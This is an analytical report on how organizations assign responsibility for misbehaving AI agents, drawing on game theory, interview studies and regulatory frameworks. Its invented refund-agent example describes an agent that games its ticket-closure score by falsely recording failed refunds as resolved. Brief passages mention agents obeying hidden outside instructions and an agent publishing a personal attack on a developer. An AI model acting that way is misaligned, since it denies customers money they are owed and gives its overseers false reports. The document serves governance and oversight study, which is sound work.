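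Banks have some of the most developed practice here. They employ validators to check the statistical models they use for decisions such as whom to lend to. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other US regulators on April 17, calls for validators to assess whether a model's design makes sense, compare its outputs with what actually happened, and keep monitoring it as conditions change. The experts who challenge a model should be independent of its developers and have enough standing to get it changed.

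Comparing outputs with real outcomes could expose an agent that scores well but produces bad results. But a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance, on the grounds that they are novel and changing quickly. Banks must use their own risk practices to decide how to govern them. The guidance isn't binding and is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to KPMG, the regulators plan to request information on generative and agentic AI. Until the guidance covers these systems, a bank may have a well-staffed validation team whose written procedures don't cover the bank's AI customer service agent.

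Outside banking, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Transparency in AI*, interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK whose employers use AI in core business processes. Ten described departments working in silos, and ten wanted clearer lines of responsibility. Compliance teams were often cut off from the operations they were supposed to oversee. Some interviewees said departments wanted to leave their own AI compliance to another department, especially the paperwork, which they saw as a distraction from their main job.

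Interviewees' views also varied by role. Technical staff talked about weaknesses in the system, while people in marketing or business development tended to hold outside providers or the compliance department accountable. Three interviewees reported new AI committees with members from several departments. Such a committee can bring the right people together, but it can't stop a problem until it meets.

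McCormack and colleagues recruited interviewees through their own professional networks and spoke to no machine learning engineers. The reluctance they report was mostly about documentation, and people who avoid compliance forms might still respond quickly to an agent that was harming customers. The interviews do support a narrower worry that the department responsible for checking the agent may learn little about how it behaves after approval.

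### An invented example: the refund agent

Suppose a retailer uses an agent to handle 1,000 refund requests a week and scores it on the share of tickets it closes. About 60 refunds a week fail, mostly because the customer's card has expired. The agent is supposed to pass these to a person, which leaves the ticket open. Then a product manager adds a line to its instructions stressing the closure target, and the agent starts marking the failed refunds as resolved. Its score rises from 94% to nearly 100%. There is no attacker, leaked data or downtime, but at an average refund of $50, customers don't receive about $3,000 a week that they are owed.

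Security sees the agent's own account changing a field that it has permission to change. No alert goes off.

Engineering's monitor counts failed calls to the payment service, but "card expired" is a valid reply, so it doesn't count those calls as failures. Response times are normal, and nothing has crashed.

The product manager sees the best score since launch. Complaints take a week or two to arrive because customers expect refunds to be slow. Some customers complain through the same chat window, where the agent opens a new ticket and may close that one too.

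Legal and privacy staff see nothing until a customer makes a formal claim or a consumer regulator writes to the organization. The false entry in the customer's record is incorrect personal data, but it did not result from a security breach.

Risk staff approved the agent in the spring and will review it in the autumn. A reviewer who read only the rising score in their file would be reassured. Comparing a sample of resolved tickets with actual payments would reveal the problem in an afternoon.

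The first person to notice might work outside the five departments, such as a finance clerk who finds that the company has paid fewer refunds than it promised, or a supervisor in the call center. Say the supervisor tells the product manager after three weeks, when about 180 customers are affected. The product manager reports a bug to engineering. The engineers find that the payment service and the ticket software both work as designed, and correctly point out that the new instruction came from product. The product manager replies, also correctly, that nobody told the agent to lie.

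The departments would probably still fix the problem. Finance would pay the customers, and an engineer would change the software so that only a confirmed payment could close a ticket. But they could easily stop there, without checking whether the agent also makes false entries when it handles exchanges or warranty claims. No department has an obvious reason to investigate that, and nobody may be responsible for finding out why the agent made the false entries.

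A human clerk with the same target might do the same thing. Retailers know this, and many have supervisors check a sample of clerks' work. If the retailer had kept that check when the agent took over, someone would have caught the false entries within about a week. The gap in this example arose largely because the retailer dropped an old control, and a company could avoid it without creating a new department.

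### Who would normally respond

In the table, "leads" means the department would normally open and run the case, "joins" means it would help if asked, and a dash means it would normally have no part. Cells marked "evidence" are based on a source, and the others are inferences from the departments' usual work.

| Misbehavior | Security | Legal and privacy | Engineering | Product | Risk, compliance and audit |
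|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent follows an outsider's hidden instructions | Leads (evidence) | Joins | Joins | – | Joins |
| Customer or employee uses the model to do harm | Leads | Joins | Joins (evidence) | – | Joins |
| Model reveals personal data | Joins | Leads (evidence) | Joins | – | Joins |
| Agent deletes live data by mistake | Joins | – | Leads | Joins | – |
| Model gives customers wrong or offensive answers | – | – | Leads (evidence) | Joins | – |
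| Agent games its score | – | – | Joins | Joins | – |

Only four of the 30 cells rest on evidence, and that evidence varies in strength. Pustozerova and colleagues' account of security reporting and Troester-Falk's division of work both support the cell on hidden instructions. Troester-Falk also includes incident response among the policies that privacy teams may keep, which supports the cell on personal data. The other two cells rest on Chen and colleagues, who describe engineers blocking a malicious user who had bypassed a size limit, and other engineers dealing with poor or inappropriate output. Both cases come from a supplier, and a deployer's engineers might have less power to act.

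The dashes have exceptions. A wrong answer that causes a lawsuit will involve the lawyers, and a large deletion will reach the risk committee. Some companies will also have assigned these cases to a particular team.

No department leads in the last row, which rests entirely on inference. *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* offers some support in principle, arguing that a harmful action by an agent may involve the model, the person who wrote the instructions, the owner of the tool or the manager who approved it, and that no standard responsibility chart settles which of them is responsible. But none of the interview studies asked who would take charge of a case like the refund agent's. Deng and colleagues found that most research concerned older, predictive systems and that few studies had looked at product managers, lawyers and compliance staff.

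A company could test the last row by asking an agent's operators, reviewers, owners and affected users the same questions and comparing their answers, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends. If the retailer's staff all named the same person for the refund case, and that person agreed, the row would have a leader.

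## Why shared responsibility can end in nobody acting

All five departments could have helped with the refund agent, but none of them had to take the lead. Spreading responsibility this way makes it hard to say afterwards who was to blame, and may make it hard to get anyone to act in time. Political theorists have written about the first problem and game theorists about the second. Engineers, meanwhile, have a simple model in which extra departments make an organization safer.

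### The problem of many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) argued that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. He named this "the problem of many hands". People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top or the whole group, but Thompson thinks both responses distort the idea of responsibility. He would instead judge officials personally, holding them responsible for an outcome insofar as they caused it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Thompson (2004), in *The Problem of Many Hands*, adds that one official can be more responsible than another without owing correspondingly more compensation.

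*Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) applies these tests to large organizations, where a common excuse is "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." This is often true, because staff are interchangeable. But if it excuses one person, it excuses all the others too, and nobody is responsible. Thompson therefore counts an action as a cause if the outcome would have depended on it had no other action been sufficient to produce that outcome. Under this test, an engineering manager's approval of an agent that should have failed its review counts as a cause even if a deputy would have approved it anyway.

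Thompson also recommends describing the outcome narrowly. It may be impossible to name the person who caused the environmental damage from the Gulf oil spill, but easier to find who skipped the usual safety precautions when drilling the well. Similarly, fewer people contribute to a failure to compare an agent's records with the payments than to the broader outcome of the agent harming customers. Ignorance is a weak excuse for executives who should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. This could include an executive who sets an agent a demanding target and never checks how the agent meets it.

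Thompson accepts that this approach has a limit. Even after everyone has taken their share of the blame, the harm may be far greater than all the individual faults put together.

### Inside one organization and between several

*No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) separates two versions of the problem. Inside an organization, roles, teams or levels of management share accountability, so that nobody can identify one person who has to answer. The same thing happens between organizations along a supply chain, for example among a supplier, a deployer and the system's users.

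The researchers searched a database of academic papers, narrowed 472 results to a handful, and followed citations to reach a final set of 15. They also reanalyzed 27 interviews with AI professionals from their earlier project. They sorted 315 passages from the papers and 248 from the interviews into 20 themes. Diffusion inside an organization accounts for 25 passages from the papers and 23 from the interviews, and diffusion between organizations for 24 of each. These counts measure how much material there is on each theme, not how common either problem is, and only one member of the team coded the interviews.

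The paper's main thesis is that some arrangements make accountability unachievable however hard people try, but Nguyen and colleagues don't apply it to a company with no owner for its agent. They place the conditions on a scale. At one end is the attempt to hold an AI system itself accountable, which they consider hopeless because the system can't experience punishment or remorse. At the other end is diffusion of responsibility inside an organization. They think clear allocation of responsibility, combined with tracking, may be enough to address it, though they did not test this.

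Diffusion of responsibility looks harder to fix between organizations than within one. Trade secrets and missing documents make a failure harder to trace from one organization to another, and each side can blame the other. One engineer, in an interview, compared this to Boeing blaming a parts supplier. A chief executive can order two departments to settle who switches off an agent, but can bind a supplier's staff only through a contract.

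Nguyen and colleagues turned their themes into 20 diagnostic questions and applied them to OpenClaw, open-source software for running agents. An OpenClaw agent had published a personal attack on a maintainer of a programming library who had rejected its code, and for over a week nobody could identify the person running the agent. Nguyen and colleagues found 17 of the 20 conditions that the questions check for. OpenClaw is an extreme case, with hundreds of contributors and a license that disclaims all liability, so it is a poor guide to how an ordinary company would score.

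### The volunteer's dilemma

Even when everyone knows about a problem, each person may wait for someone else to deal with it. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) analyzes this as a game. Suppose *n* departments know that an agent is misbehaving. Any of them can fix the problem at a cost *c*, mostly in staff time. If at least one does, every department gains *b*, which is larger than *c*. They all decide at the same time, without talking to each other. Each department would prefer that another do the work, but would do it itself if it knew that no other would.

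A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices that nobody can improve on by changing only their own. This game has *n* equilibria in which exactly one department acts and the others rely on it. Diekmann (1993) points out that players usually can't reach these without coordination, because the game doesn't determine which of them should act. It also has one symmetric equilibrium, in which every department acts with the same probability. For that to be stable, acting and waiting must be equally good, or every department would choose the better one.

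Let *q* be the probability that a department does nothing. Acting is worth *b* − *c* for certain. Waiting is worth *b* unless all the other *n* − 1 departments also do nothing, which happens with probability *q*^(*n* − 1). Setting the two equal gives:

*b* − *c* = *b* × (1 − *q*^(*n* − 1))

So *q*^(*n* − 1) = *c*/*b*, and *q* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n* − 1)). The chance that all *n* departments do nothing is *q*^*n*, or:

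(*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n* − 1))

Suppose the fix costs a quarter of what each department would gain, so *c*/*b* = 0.25. With two departments, each does nothing 25% of the time, and the chance that neither acts is 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6%. With five, each does nothing about 71% of the time, and the chance that nobody acts is about 18%. Each department becomes less likely to act, and the extra departments don't make up for it. A single department would always act, because its gain exceeds its cost.

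That last result depends on *b* being larger than *c*. A department that gains little from helping the company's customers, and expects to be left responsible for the agent afterwards, might reasonably do nothing even if no one else could help. Reducing the number of departments wouldn't solve that. The assumption that players don't communicate also matters, since Diekmann found a definite answer to what a rational player should do only when players can communicate freely. Managers can talk to each other, so the model fits best before anyone has raised the problem.

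### What people do in experiments

Laboratory experiments have given little support to the prediction that larger groups fail more often. In *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018), 648 people played the game once. Everyone in a group received 10 euros if anyone volunteered, and volunteering cost either 5 or 8 euros. The formula predicts a volunteer in about 52% of groups of 15 at the lower cost and 21% at the higher. All 12 groups of that size had a volunteer, as did all four larger groups.

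Groups of three did much worse. Somebody volunteered in 67% of them at the lower cost, close to the predicted 65%, and in 41% at the higher cost, above the predicted 28%. In the rest, everyone held back and the group got nothing. A company with a handful of departments is closer in size to these groups than to a crowd of 100.

Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma*, also found that individuals volunteered less in larger groups, as the theory predicts. But contrary to the theory, larger groups were less likely to have no volunteer at all. The 6% and 18% above are therefore better read as an illustration of how waiting can go wrong than as a forecast that five departments will do worse than two.

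Large groups succeed partly because some people want to be the one who helps. In *Let Me, or Let George?*, Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017) let people give up some money to help a group member who had missed out on a $10 bonus. Between 15% and 36% were eager to be the one who paid, depending on the cost and on whether helpers got public recognition. But when the cost rose from $1 to $4, around 40% would not help even if nobody else could, roughly double the share at $1. A department that takes on a misbehaving agent may face weeks of work and some of the blame, so its decision could be harder than these laboratory results suggest.

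The purpose of a task also seems to matter. In *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025) hired more than 2,000 online workers to rate comments for hate speech, then offered everyone in a team a bonus if one member did another round. Between 51% and 55% volunteered, whether the team had 3, 30 or 300 members. Team size did make a difference in a further experiment, where the researchers told workers that the extra round had no use beyond the bonus. This is encouraging for companies whose staff care about the harm an agent does, though these workers had no bosses or budgets to worry about.

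### The redundancy model

Engineers often add backup parts so that a machine keeps working when one part fails. Institutional Investor's *Fail safe operations failing to be safe* quotes the political scientist Scott Sagan as summarizing the theory that even unreliable parts can make a reliable system if they are independent and work in parallel.

If departments are the parts and each independently catches a failure with probability *p*, each misses it with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* of them miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* = 0.5, extra departments help a great deal, since one department misses half of all failures, two together miss 25%, and five together miss about 3%.

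But independence is a strong assumption. In a passage that Farnam Street reproduces, Sagan warns that parts designed to be independent may not be. Departments may all rely on the same dashboard, or all have alarms that only an intruder or a crash would set off. Suppose a fifth of failures are invisible to every department, and each department has an even chance of independently catching any of the rest. The chance that all *n* departments miss a failure is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5^*n*, which never falls below 20% however many departments the company adds.

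| Departments | Nobody acts (volunteer's dilemma, *c*/*b* = 0.25) | All miss it (independent, *p* = 0.5) | All miss it (one-fifth shared blind spot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 50% | 60% |
| 2 | 6.3% | 25% | 40% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 30% |
| 5 | 17.7% | 3.1% | 22.5% |

The values depend on invented inputs, so only whether each column rises or falls means much. The models also cover different duties. The redundancy model mainly covers watching the system, since a department can't report a problem it never noticed. The volunteer's dilemma applies once departments have noticed a problem and someone has to stop or repair the system.

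### When extra departments help

Every department is likely to miss an alignment failure, as happened with the refund agent's false entries. A sixth department with the usual alarms would help little, but one person who checks a sample of the agent's work against what happened could help a lot, because that check fails for different reasons than the alarms do.

Whether each department has its own duty to report also matters. Suppose that any department that sees a failure and stays silent faces a penalty larger than *c*, even if another department reports it. Each department is then better off reporting whatever the others do, and the volunteer's dilemma disappears. Some departments will report the same failure, but this does little harm. Duplicate repairs are riskier because two teams changing the same agent at once could make things worse, so a duty on everyone suits reporting better than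 repair.

Without such a duty, knowing that others have seen the problem can keep people quiet. Hussain, Shu and colleagues studied why managers don't hear about problems that their staff all know about (*The voice bystander effect*, 2019). They surveyed 132 employees and their managers at a large electronics company, and ran two experiments, one with 163 students and one with 440 working adults (Maryland Smith, *The Science of Open Secrets at Work*, 2019). The more widely people thought a problem was known, the less willing each was to raise it. This held after the researchers allowed for whether people felt safe speaking up and whether they thought it would make any difference.

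Of these experiments, this one is the closest to a company with a misbehaving agent. It suggests that sending the same alert to five departments could make each less likely to report the misbehavior. Showing whether anyone has taken the case would help, but perhaps not enough. Weesie (1994) explains in *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma* that when players can see what the others do, each must decide how long to wait for someone else to go first, and the delay itself does harm.

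People may also watch less carefully when they trust others to watch. Sagan made this argument about guards at nuclear plants in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), and Bunn examined the numbers in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004). In Sagan's model, one guard is 75% effective, and each extra guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Under the redundancy formula, two guards together are 84% effective, but five are only 56% effective and six are useless.

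Bunn replied that the result depends heavily on how the shirking works. If each extra guard instead cuts the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current level, five guards are 92% effective, or 99% if the cut is 5%. Bunn found no public data to show which assumption is right, but said exercises with mock attackers could supply some. A company could run a similar test by planting a harmless failure in an agent's work and seeing which departments report it.

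### The case for sharing responsibility

A single owner is also a single point of failure. That person may be on holiday, may misjudge the problem, or may have approved the agent and not want to admit the mistake. Gammill (1974) argues in *Software Reliability* that rigid hierarchies handle details reliably but can't compensate for incompetence or immorality at the top. More diffuse organizations may mishandle details, but they survive failures of leadership and are more likely to respond suitably to complex problems. This general argument rests on reasoning rather than measurement, but it applies well to AI agents, because handling their failures often requires knowledge from several departments.

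Involving more people can also add safeguards. Bunn notes that a larger guard force makes it possible to require two people to be present for critical tasks, so that one dishonest guard can't cause a catastrophe. A company could likewise require two departments to agree before an agent gets access to live customer data, which would limit the damage from one careless approval.

Shared responsibility works when each department knows which part is its own. The volunteer's dilemma arises when several departments could do the same job and none of them has to. If engineering must stop the agent, finance must repay the customers and legal must answer the regulator, no department has a reason to wait for another to do its work. They may still wait for each other to do a job that nobody thought to assign.

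Thompson concedes, with some irony, that the proposed remedy for many hands is to create more of them, "but with more precisely defined responsibilities". The extra people would oversee how the organization is set up and change it, or recommend changes, before a flaw leads to disaster. If they failed, everyone would know whom to blame. They need to be independent of the people they oversee and to know the organization well, but meeting one requirement can make it harder to meet the other. For example, an internal auditor who is independent of the team that runs an agent may learn that the agent has been cutting corners only if someone on that team mentions it.

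## What standards and laws tell deployers to assign

Governments and standards bodies have started to define responsibilities for AI more precisely, as Thompson recommends. Some of their texts are voluntary guidance, while others carry fines. They differ on whether a deployer must choose a particular person or only define a role, whether the duties continue after launch, and whether anyone gets the power to stop the system.

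### Singapore's four groups

On January 22, 2026, Singapore launched the world's first framework for organizations that deploy AI agents, according to CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, wrote it and has since revised it with feedback from more than 60 companies. The latest version of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), version 1.5 (published May 20, updated June 5), illustrates how an organization might divide the work among four groups.

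"Key decision makers" are board members, executives, managing directors and department leaders. They set the goals for using agents, define the permitted uses (including limits on the data an agent can access), and choose the overall approach to governance, including how problems are escalated. Their tasks do not include responding when someone escalates a problem. They hold the duty to approve, but the group is so broad that an engineer with a new agent still has to find out which of them can approve it.

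Under IMDA's scheme, product teams include product managers, designers and engineers. They define the agent's design and requirements, plan any phased rollout, build and test the agent, monitor it after launch, and teach users to use it responsibly. These duties cover watching and, presumably, most of repair. In the refund example, the product manager and the engineers disagreed about whose fault the false entries were. Both would belong to this group, so the scheme wouldn't settle their disagreement.

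Cybersecurity teams set baseline guardrails and secure templates for the technical teams. They also regularly attack their own system to find its weaknesses (red teaming) and work out how an attacker might get in (threat modeling). They are the only group whose description mentions responding to incidents, and it does so in the context of cyber threats. An incident team would handle an agent that falsely closes tickets only if somebody decided to treat the case as a security matter.

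Users, the people who rely on an agent's output in their work, are supposed to use it ethically, attend training, follow company policy and report bugs promptly. Prompt reporting could matter a great deal, since a call center supervisor may know about a problem weeks before the product team does. The allocation doesn't specify who receives the reports.

The four groups don't include legal, privacy, compliance or audit staff, and the listed tasks don't include switching off an agent, finding out why it misbehaved or compensating a customer. IMDA offers the list as an illustration, so a company can add these, but one that copied the list unchanged into a responsibility chart would leave out those staff and tasks.

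This is a little surprising, because IMDA recognizes that agents can fail without an attacker. It warns about agents whose plans contradict what the user intended. It also describes a customer support agent that grants refunds to settle complaints quickly while a second agent, built to protect revenue, blocks the large ones. It doesn't assign either problem to a group.

One of the framework's case studies comes closer to naming an owner. PwC Singapore built a system of three agents to draft sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" confirms that the use is appropriate and remains accountable for responsible use and human oversight. A technology risk team advises on controls, an in-house unit called the AI Factory builds and maintains the system, and specialists review the drafts before anyone relies on them. This is an easy case because a bad draft does no harm until someone uses it,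 whereas a refund agent acts before anyone reads its work. Even here, the published division of tasks doesn't cover who would shut the system down.

Dayos, a company that automates business software, is more specific about monitoring. Its IT support agent resolves about 60% of tickets without an engineer, and a designated reviewer regularly audits a sample of the agent's recorded reasoning. IMDA warns elsewhere in the framework that an agent's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions, so the reviewer might learn more by checking outcomes, such as whether a password reset worked.

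IMDA recommends that deployers use contracts with suppliers to settle who must do what, and reconsider the deployment if the remaining gaps exceed their tolerance for risk. It also recommends asking suppliers for logs of the agent's tool use. If a supplier can't provide such features, the deployer could build its own agent or restrict what the agent can access.

Singapore's framework for agentic AI is voluntary. MDDI's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), describes it as guidance, and the framework's lists of tasks mostly begin with "can include".

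### NIST and the power to deactivate

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* in January 2023, before agents were common. The framework lists numbered outcomes that a well-run organization should achieve, and the Govern 2 group covers accountability. Under Govern 2.1, the organization documents the roles, responsibilities and lines of communication for managing AI risk and makes them clear to its staff. Govern 2.2 covers training for staff and partners. Govern 2.3 makes executive leadership responsible for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI.

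A company could have a chief executive who accepts responsibility for AI risk, a policy that defines a dozen roles, and training that everyone attends, and still not know who turns off the refund agent.

The useful text is in a different part of the framework, on managing risks once an organization has found them. Manage 2.4 calls for mechanisms to override, disengage or deactivate a system whose performance or results are inconsistent with its intended use, and for people who understand that this is their responsibility. Manage 2.3 covers responding to previously unidentified risks, and Manage 4.1 covers monitoring and incident response after deployment.

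The condition in Manage 2.4 suits alignment failures well because it doesn't require an attacker or a data breach. But applying it depends on someone having recorded the intended use properly. False entries look like success if the retailer's documents describe the agent's purpose as "resolve refund tickets quickly", but they are grounds for switching the agent off if the documents say "get customers the money they are owed".

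NIST lets each organization decide which person is responsible. Its framework is voluntary, and NIST doesn't check whether anyone follows it.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the management system

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, sets requirements for an "AI management system", which means the policies, roles, reviews and records an organization uses to control its AI. An organization can hire an outside auditor to certify that it meets the standard.

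Clause 5.3 requires top management to assign responsibilities and authorities for the relevant roles and communicate them within the organization. It specifies only two responsibilities: making sure that the management system meets the standard, and reporting to top management on how well it performs. A compliance manager could hold both without ever having seen the refund agent.

The controls in Annex A deal more directly with individual AI systems. A.3.2 requires the organization to define and allocate AI roles according to its needs, and the accompanying guidance suggests areas that may need them, including safety, performance, human oversight and supplier relationships. A.10.2 requires the organization to allocate responsibilities between itself and its partners, suppliers, customers and other third parties. The organization therefore at least has to discuss who fixes a supplier's model,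 although the supplier may not want that responsibility.

Control A.3.3 might help the retailer most. It requires a process for reporting concerns about the organization's role with respect to an AI system throughout the system's life. The guidance recommends qualified staff with the power to investigate and resolve those concerns, and protection from reprisals. A call center supervisor could then report the trouble to someone other than the product manager, whose closure target caused it.

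The standard also covers monitoring, repairs and updates after launch (A.6.2.6). Under clause 10.2, an organization that finds a "nonconformity", meaning a failure to meet a requirement, must correct it, look for the cause and check whether similar ones exist. The retailer's departments were likely to skip that last check when they fixed refunds and forgot about exchanges and warranty claims. But the clause applies only if the false entries break a requirement, and they might not if the agent's only written requirement is a closure rate.

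No control expressly gives a person the power to switch a system off. The guidance suggests human reviewers with authority to override an AI system's decisions, but that authority is narrower because a reviewer could reverse individual refund decisions while the agent kept making new ones. An organization can also leave out an Annex A control if it justifies the omission in writing. The standard is voluntary unless a contract or law requires it.

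### Article 26 of the EU AI Act

Article 26(2) of the EU's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign human oversight to "natural persons" who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A natural person is a human being, as opposed to a company, so listing "product team" would not be enough. Several people can share the job, and the article doesn't require the deployer to publish their names.

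When a system misbehaves, the overseer's "authority" is what matters most, and Article 14 partly specifies what it covers. The supplier must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can detect anomalies, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. The deployer has to assign this oversight to someone competent and allow them to stop the system.

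After launch, the deployer must monitor the system according to the supplier's instructions and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the supplier and the authorities and suspend use. It must also report serious incidents. These duties fall on the organization as a whole, so a company could assign one person to oversight without deciding who contacts the regulator.

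Article 27 partly fills that gap for public bodies, private providers of public services, and deployers that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Before first using most kinds of high-risk systems, they must assess how the systems will affect fundamental rights. The assessment must describe how they will implement human oversight and what they will do if the risks materialize, including their arrangements for internal governance and complaints.

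The main limit is the definition of "high-risk", which covers AI in certain regulated products and a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring, school admissions, credit scoring and access to public benefits. The list doesn't include a retailer's refund agent or a coding assistant.

Hiring is a high-risk use under the EU AI Act. Suppose an employer's recruiting agent scores better when managers accept its shortlists without comment, and it starts leaving out people with unusual careers because managers tend to ask questions about them. X0PA, a recruitment software company in IMDA's case studies, already trains users to notice when agents misinterpret such careers. Under Article 26, the employer would need a person with the training to notice the pattern and the authority to act on it. If the pattern amounted to discrimination, the employer would also have to suspend the agent. If the employer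 had built the agent itself from a general-purpose model, it would probably also count as the provider and would have to repair the agent.

No employer has these duties yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The duties for the listed uses now begin on December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products on August 2, 2028. Once the duties apply, a deployer that breaches Article 26 could face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small firms, whichever is lower).

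### What US banks lost and gained in 2026

Banks have assigned responsibility for statistical models for much longer. US guidance from 2011 described a "model owner", normally in the business unit that used the model, who was accountable for its use and performance. It also recommended that separate control staff have the authority to restrict the model's use.

Regulators replaced that guidance in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* recommends that banks identify the individuals responsible for key activities, from development through validation and monitoring. It doesn't use the term "model owner". It mentions limits on a model's use as a possible control when a bank can't wait for validation, but doesn't specify who should have the authority to impose them.

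The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, so its wording hardly matters for agents. Even for the models it covers, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) confirms that a bank won't face criticism merely for ignoring it, though regulators can still act if poor risk management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* faults the guidance for leaving bankers to work out many of the questions about agents themselves.

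They got some help on November 4, when the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a framework for its examiners. It is titled *Super Intelligence* (2026) because, following a recent executive order, the agency now uses that term for the technologies it used to call artificial intelligence. The OCC says the framework is mainly for generative and agentic systems, since the April guidance already covers the others.

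The governance component of the OCC's 16-component framework is the closest any US bank regulator has come to describing an owner for an agent. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), boards and senior managers may identify accountable executives and an owner for each use. Banks may document when a system needs human review or suspension. For more consequential or autonomous uses, they may also test how they would detect, contain and suspend a failing system. One form of oversight described in the framework is active monitoring by people with the authority and practical ability to intervene.

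Examiners may also consider whether a bank's monitoring, as well as tracking average performance, would catch rare events that could cause serious harm, since an agent's excellent average score can obscure them. The OCC suggests classifying systems by what could happen if they fail, so a simple agent that can move money may rank as riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

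The word "may" makes these paragraphs permissive, and Morrison Foerster stresses that the framework creates no new expectations or enforceable requirements for banks. Still, a bank that knows its examiner may ask who owns an agent has reason to prepare an answer. By June, regulators had started asking about AI in routine examinations (PYMNTS, *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI*, 2026). State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, now also have a set of questions and risk tiers (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026).

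### Named managers in the UK

Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime focuses much more on individual responsibility. Parliament created it after the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators had struggled to hold individual bankers responsible for failures that involved many people. It began with banks in 2016 and later spread to most financial firms.

A person needs a regulator's approval before taking a senior management role, and the firm must submit a statement of that person's responsibilities. Banks and the largest other firms must also assign overall responsibility for each activity and business area to a senior manager, and keep a map showing who is responsible for what. Because this process starts from everything the firm does, a gap is harder to overlook than on an ordinary responsibility chart.

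To take action against a manager under the regime's "duty of responsibility", a regulator has to show that the firm broke a regulatory requirement, that the manager was responsible for the activity in which the breach happened, and that the manager failed to take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach or stop it from continuing. The law doesn't give anyone specific power to shut down an AI agent, but a senior manager who knows about a harmful agent and leaves it running risks personal action by the regulator.

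No senior management role is specifically for AI. In its *AI Update* (2024), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers and markets, pointed to the existing chief operations role, which covers a firm's technology, and the chief risk role, which covers its risk controls. A third person may run the business that uses the AI agent. These three people may still disagree about who is responsible for an agent in the customer complaints department, but each is named and has a written job description.

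In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year on how its consumer protection rules apply to AI, and on how much assurance senior managers need about AI that could harm customers. In October the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practices. The collection is meant to help firms apply existing rules to AI, according to an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026).

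David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argued that the findings shed little light on what the regulator expects, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026). That is a problem for senior managers, whose defense depends entirely on having taken "reasonable steps". Reading a monthly report on an agent's performance might be enough, or the manager might need someone to compare the agent's records with actual payments. A manager who does too little may not find out until an enforcement case.

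The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) followed on November 24, addressed to financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. The regulator is mainly worried about agents that go beyond giving information and start moving money, arranging loans or making investments at speed, according to Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026). It also reminded firms that their obligations stay with the business and its senior managers when they use agents, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). A manager therefore can't pass the duty to the agent or its supplier.

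If a British bank used the refund agent for its own customers, it would probably breach the FCA's Consumer Duty, which requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers. The regulator could then ask the responsible senior manager why nobody had checked the closed tickets. But if an agent cheated on internal software tests, the manager's duty of responsibility would apply only if the faulty code led to a breach of some rule.

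### Which failures stay unassigned

In the table, "role" means that an organization can satisfy the instrument by defining a job or a group, and "person" means that the instrument calls for identified individuals.

| Instrument | Person or role? | Covers behavior after launch? | Power to stop the system? | Binding? | Alignment failures left unassigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDA framework, version 1.5 | Role | Yes, product teams monitor | Not in the allocation of tasks | No | Those that nobody treats as a cyber incident, once someone has to stop or explain them |
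| NIST framework | Role | Yes | Yes, under Manage 2.4 | No | Those consistent with a badly written intended use |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Role | Yes | Not expressly; guidance suggests overrides | Only through a contract or another law | Those that break no written requirement |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Person, for oversight | Yes | Yes, with Article 14 | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | All those in systems that aren't high-risk |
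| Federal Reserve guidance, April 2026 | Person, for key activities | Yes | No | No | All those in generative and agentic systems |
| OCC examiner framework, November 2026 | Person, optional | Yes | Optional | No | Any for which a bank chooses not to name an owner |
| UK senior managers regime | Person | Yes | Implied by the duty to prevent continuing breaches | Yes | Those that break no financial rule |

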